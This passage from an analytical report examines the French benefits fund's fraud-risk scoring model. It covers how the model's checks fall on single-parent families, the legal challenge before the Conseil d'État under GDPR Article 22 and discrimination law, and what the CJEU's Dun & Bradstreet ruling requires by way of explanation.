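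The working group estimated that about half of the checks would be on single-parent families if inspectors went through the top 1 per cent of scores (138,000 files), but 40 to 43 per cent if they went through the top 5 per cent (690,000 files). The fund expects to make more checks of this kind, which would lower the share on single-parent families. But going from the top 1 per cent to the top 5 per cent would still quadruple the number of these families checked, from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

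It's harder to tell how closely inspectors follow the ranking. They work from a list with the highest scores at the top, though the fund says they also use other information and plan their visits to save travel. According to the minutes, inspectors using the 2018 model left 37 per cent of files with a score of 0.9 or more unchecked for 12 months, which the working group saw as a sign that the decisions weren't automatic. But the minutes also describe inspectors as checking the top 1 per cent almost exhaustively. Both statements can be true if many more than 1 per cent of files score 0.9 or above.

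The 37 per cent is also weak evidence of human judgement. While the 2018 model was in use, the fund required a gap of 12 or 18 months between two of these checks, so inspectors may not have been allowed to check some of the files. A better test would count only the files inspectors were free to check, and see whether those they skipped differed from the rest in anything but score and location.

The fund has promised to measure how often each group faces a check under the new model and how many high-scoring files go unchecked. It will also compare the model with random selection and with picking the households that receive the most money. The last comparison would show how much the model's features add to a rule that needs no model.

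### The arguments before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature first argues that the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a person's creditworthiness could be such a decision. The fund replies that its score only helps an inspector, who decides whether to open a check. La Quadrature answers that if the score has no significant effect on who gets checked, it fails at its purpose, and the fund has no grounds for processing everyone's data to produce it.

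I think the dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which a score helps inspectors without determining what they do. But inspectors check almost all the files near the top of the list, so for those files it is hard to describe the score as one consideration among many.

The two sides also disagree about discrimination. The fund left out gender, nationality, address, online behaviour and past checks, and kept other sensitive features only if the benefit rules could explain their link to overpayments. It admits the model uses households' economic situation, which French discrimination law protects, but calls this unavoidable because most benefits depend on income. La Quadrature replies that using income to select people for checks puts them at a disadvantage, whereas using it to calculate a benefit does not.

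This is a stronger argument than one based on individual odds ratios, because it doesn't depend on how the fund coded its categories. But it doesn't settle the case, since the law allows such differences if they are a necessary and appropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The fund says its limited staff make targeting necessary. A court would need to know how many more overpayments the model finds than random checks do, and whether a less unequal method could find nearly as many. The fund told its ethics committee that the new model performed better than the old one in tests, but the minutes include no figures.

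The fund also disputes the evidence of group effects. According to La Quadrature, the fund told the court that its own statisticians' study was neither reliable nor significant, although the study covered everyone who received benefits in 2024. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, sent the court an opinion that La Quadrature says confirms the discrimination.

### What counts as an explanation in law

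Publishing a model's weights is different from explaining a decision to the person it affects. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such an explanation requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice then had to decide how much the company must disclose.

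According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must also describe the "procedure and principles" in a way that shows people which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

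Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm, so a company doesn't have to hand over its formula. Disclosing the formula wouldn't be enough if the customer couldn't understand it. Even a short formula can be hard to understand, as Dervovic and colleagues found when specialists at a bank misjudged a logistic regression with two weights.

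The ruling concerns automated decisions, so whether French households can rely on it depends on the question the Conseil d'État has to answer about Article 22. If they can, logistic regression makes the fund's duty fairly easy to meet. The fund could tell the invented single parent which values it has on file, and that the in-work benefit, the quarterly form and the total amount of benefits raised the score most. It could also calculate what the score would have been with a different income. The parent could then correct a wrong entry. The published code isn't enough for this, because it doesn't contain a household's recorded values or its score.

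An individual explanation of this kind would still not show that single-parent families make up 43 per cent of the highest scores, because no household's calculation contains that figure. A parent who wanted to challenge the score as discriminatory would need the group figures, which in this case came from the fund's statisticians and the minutes of its ethics committee.
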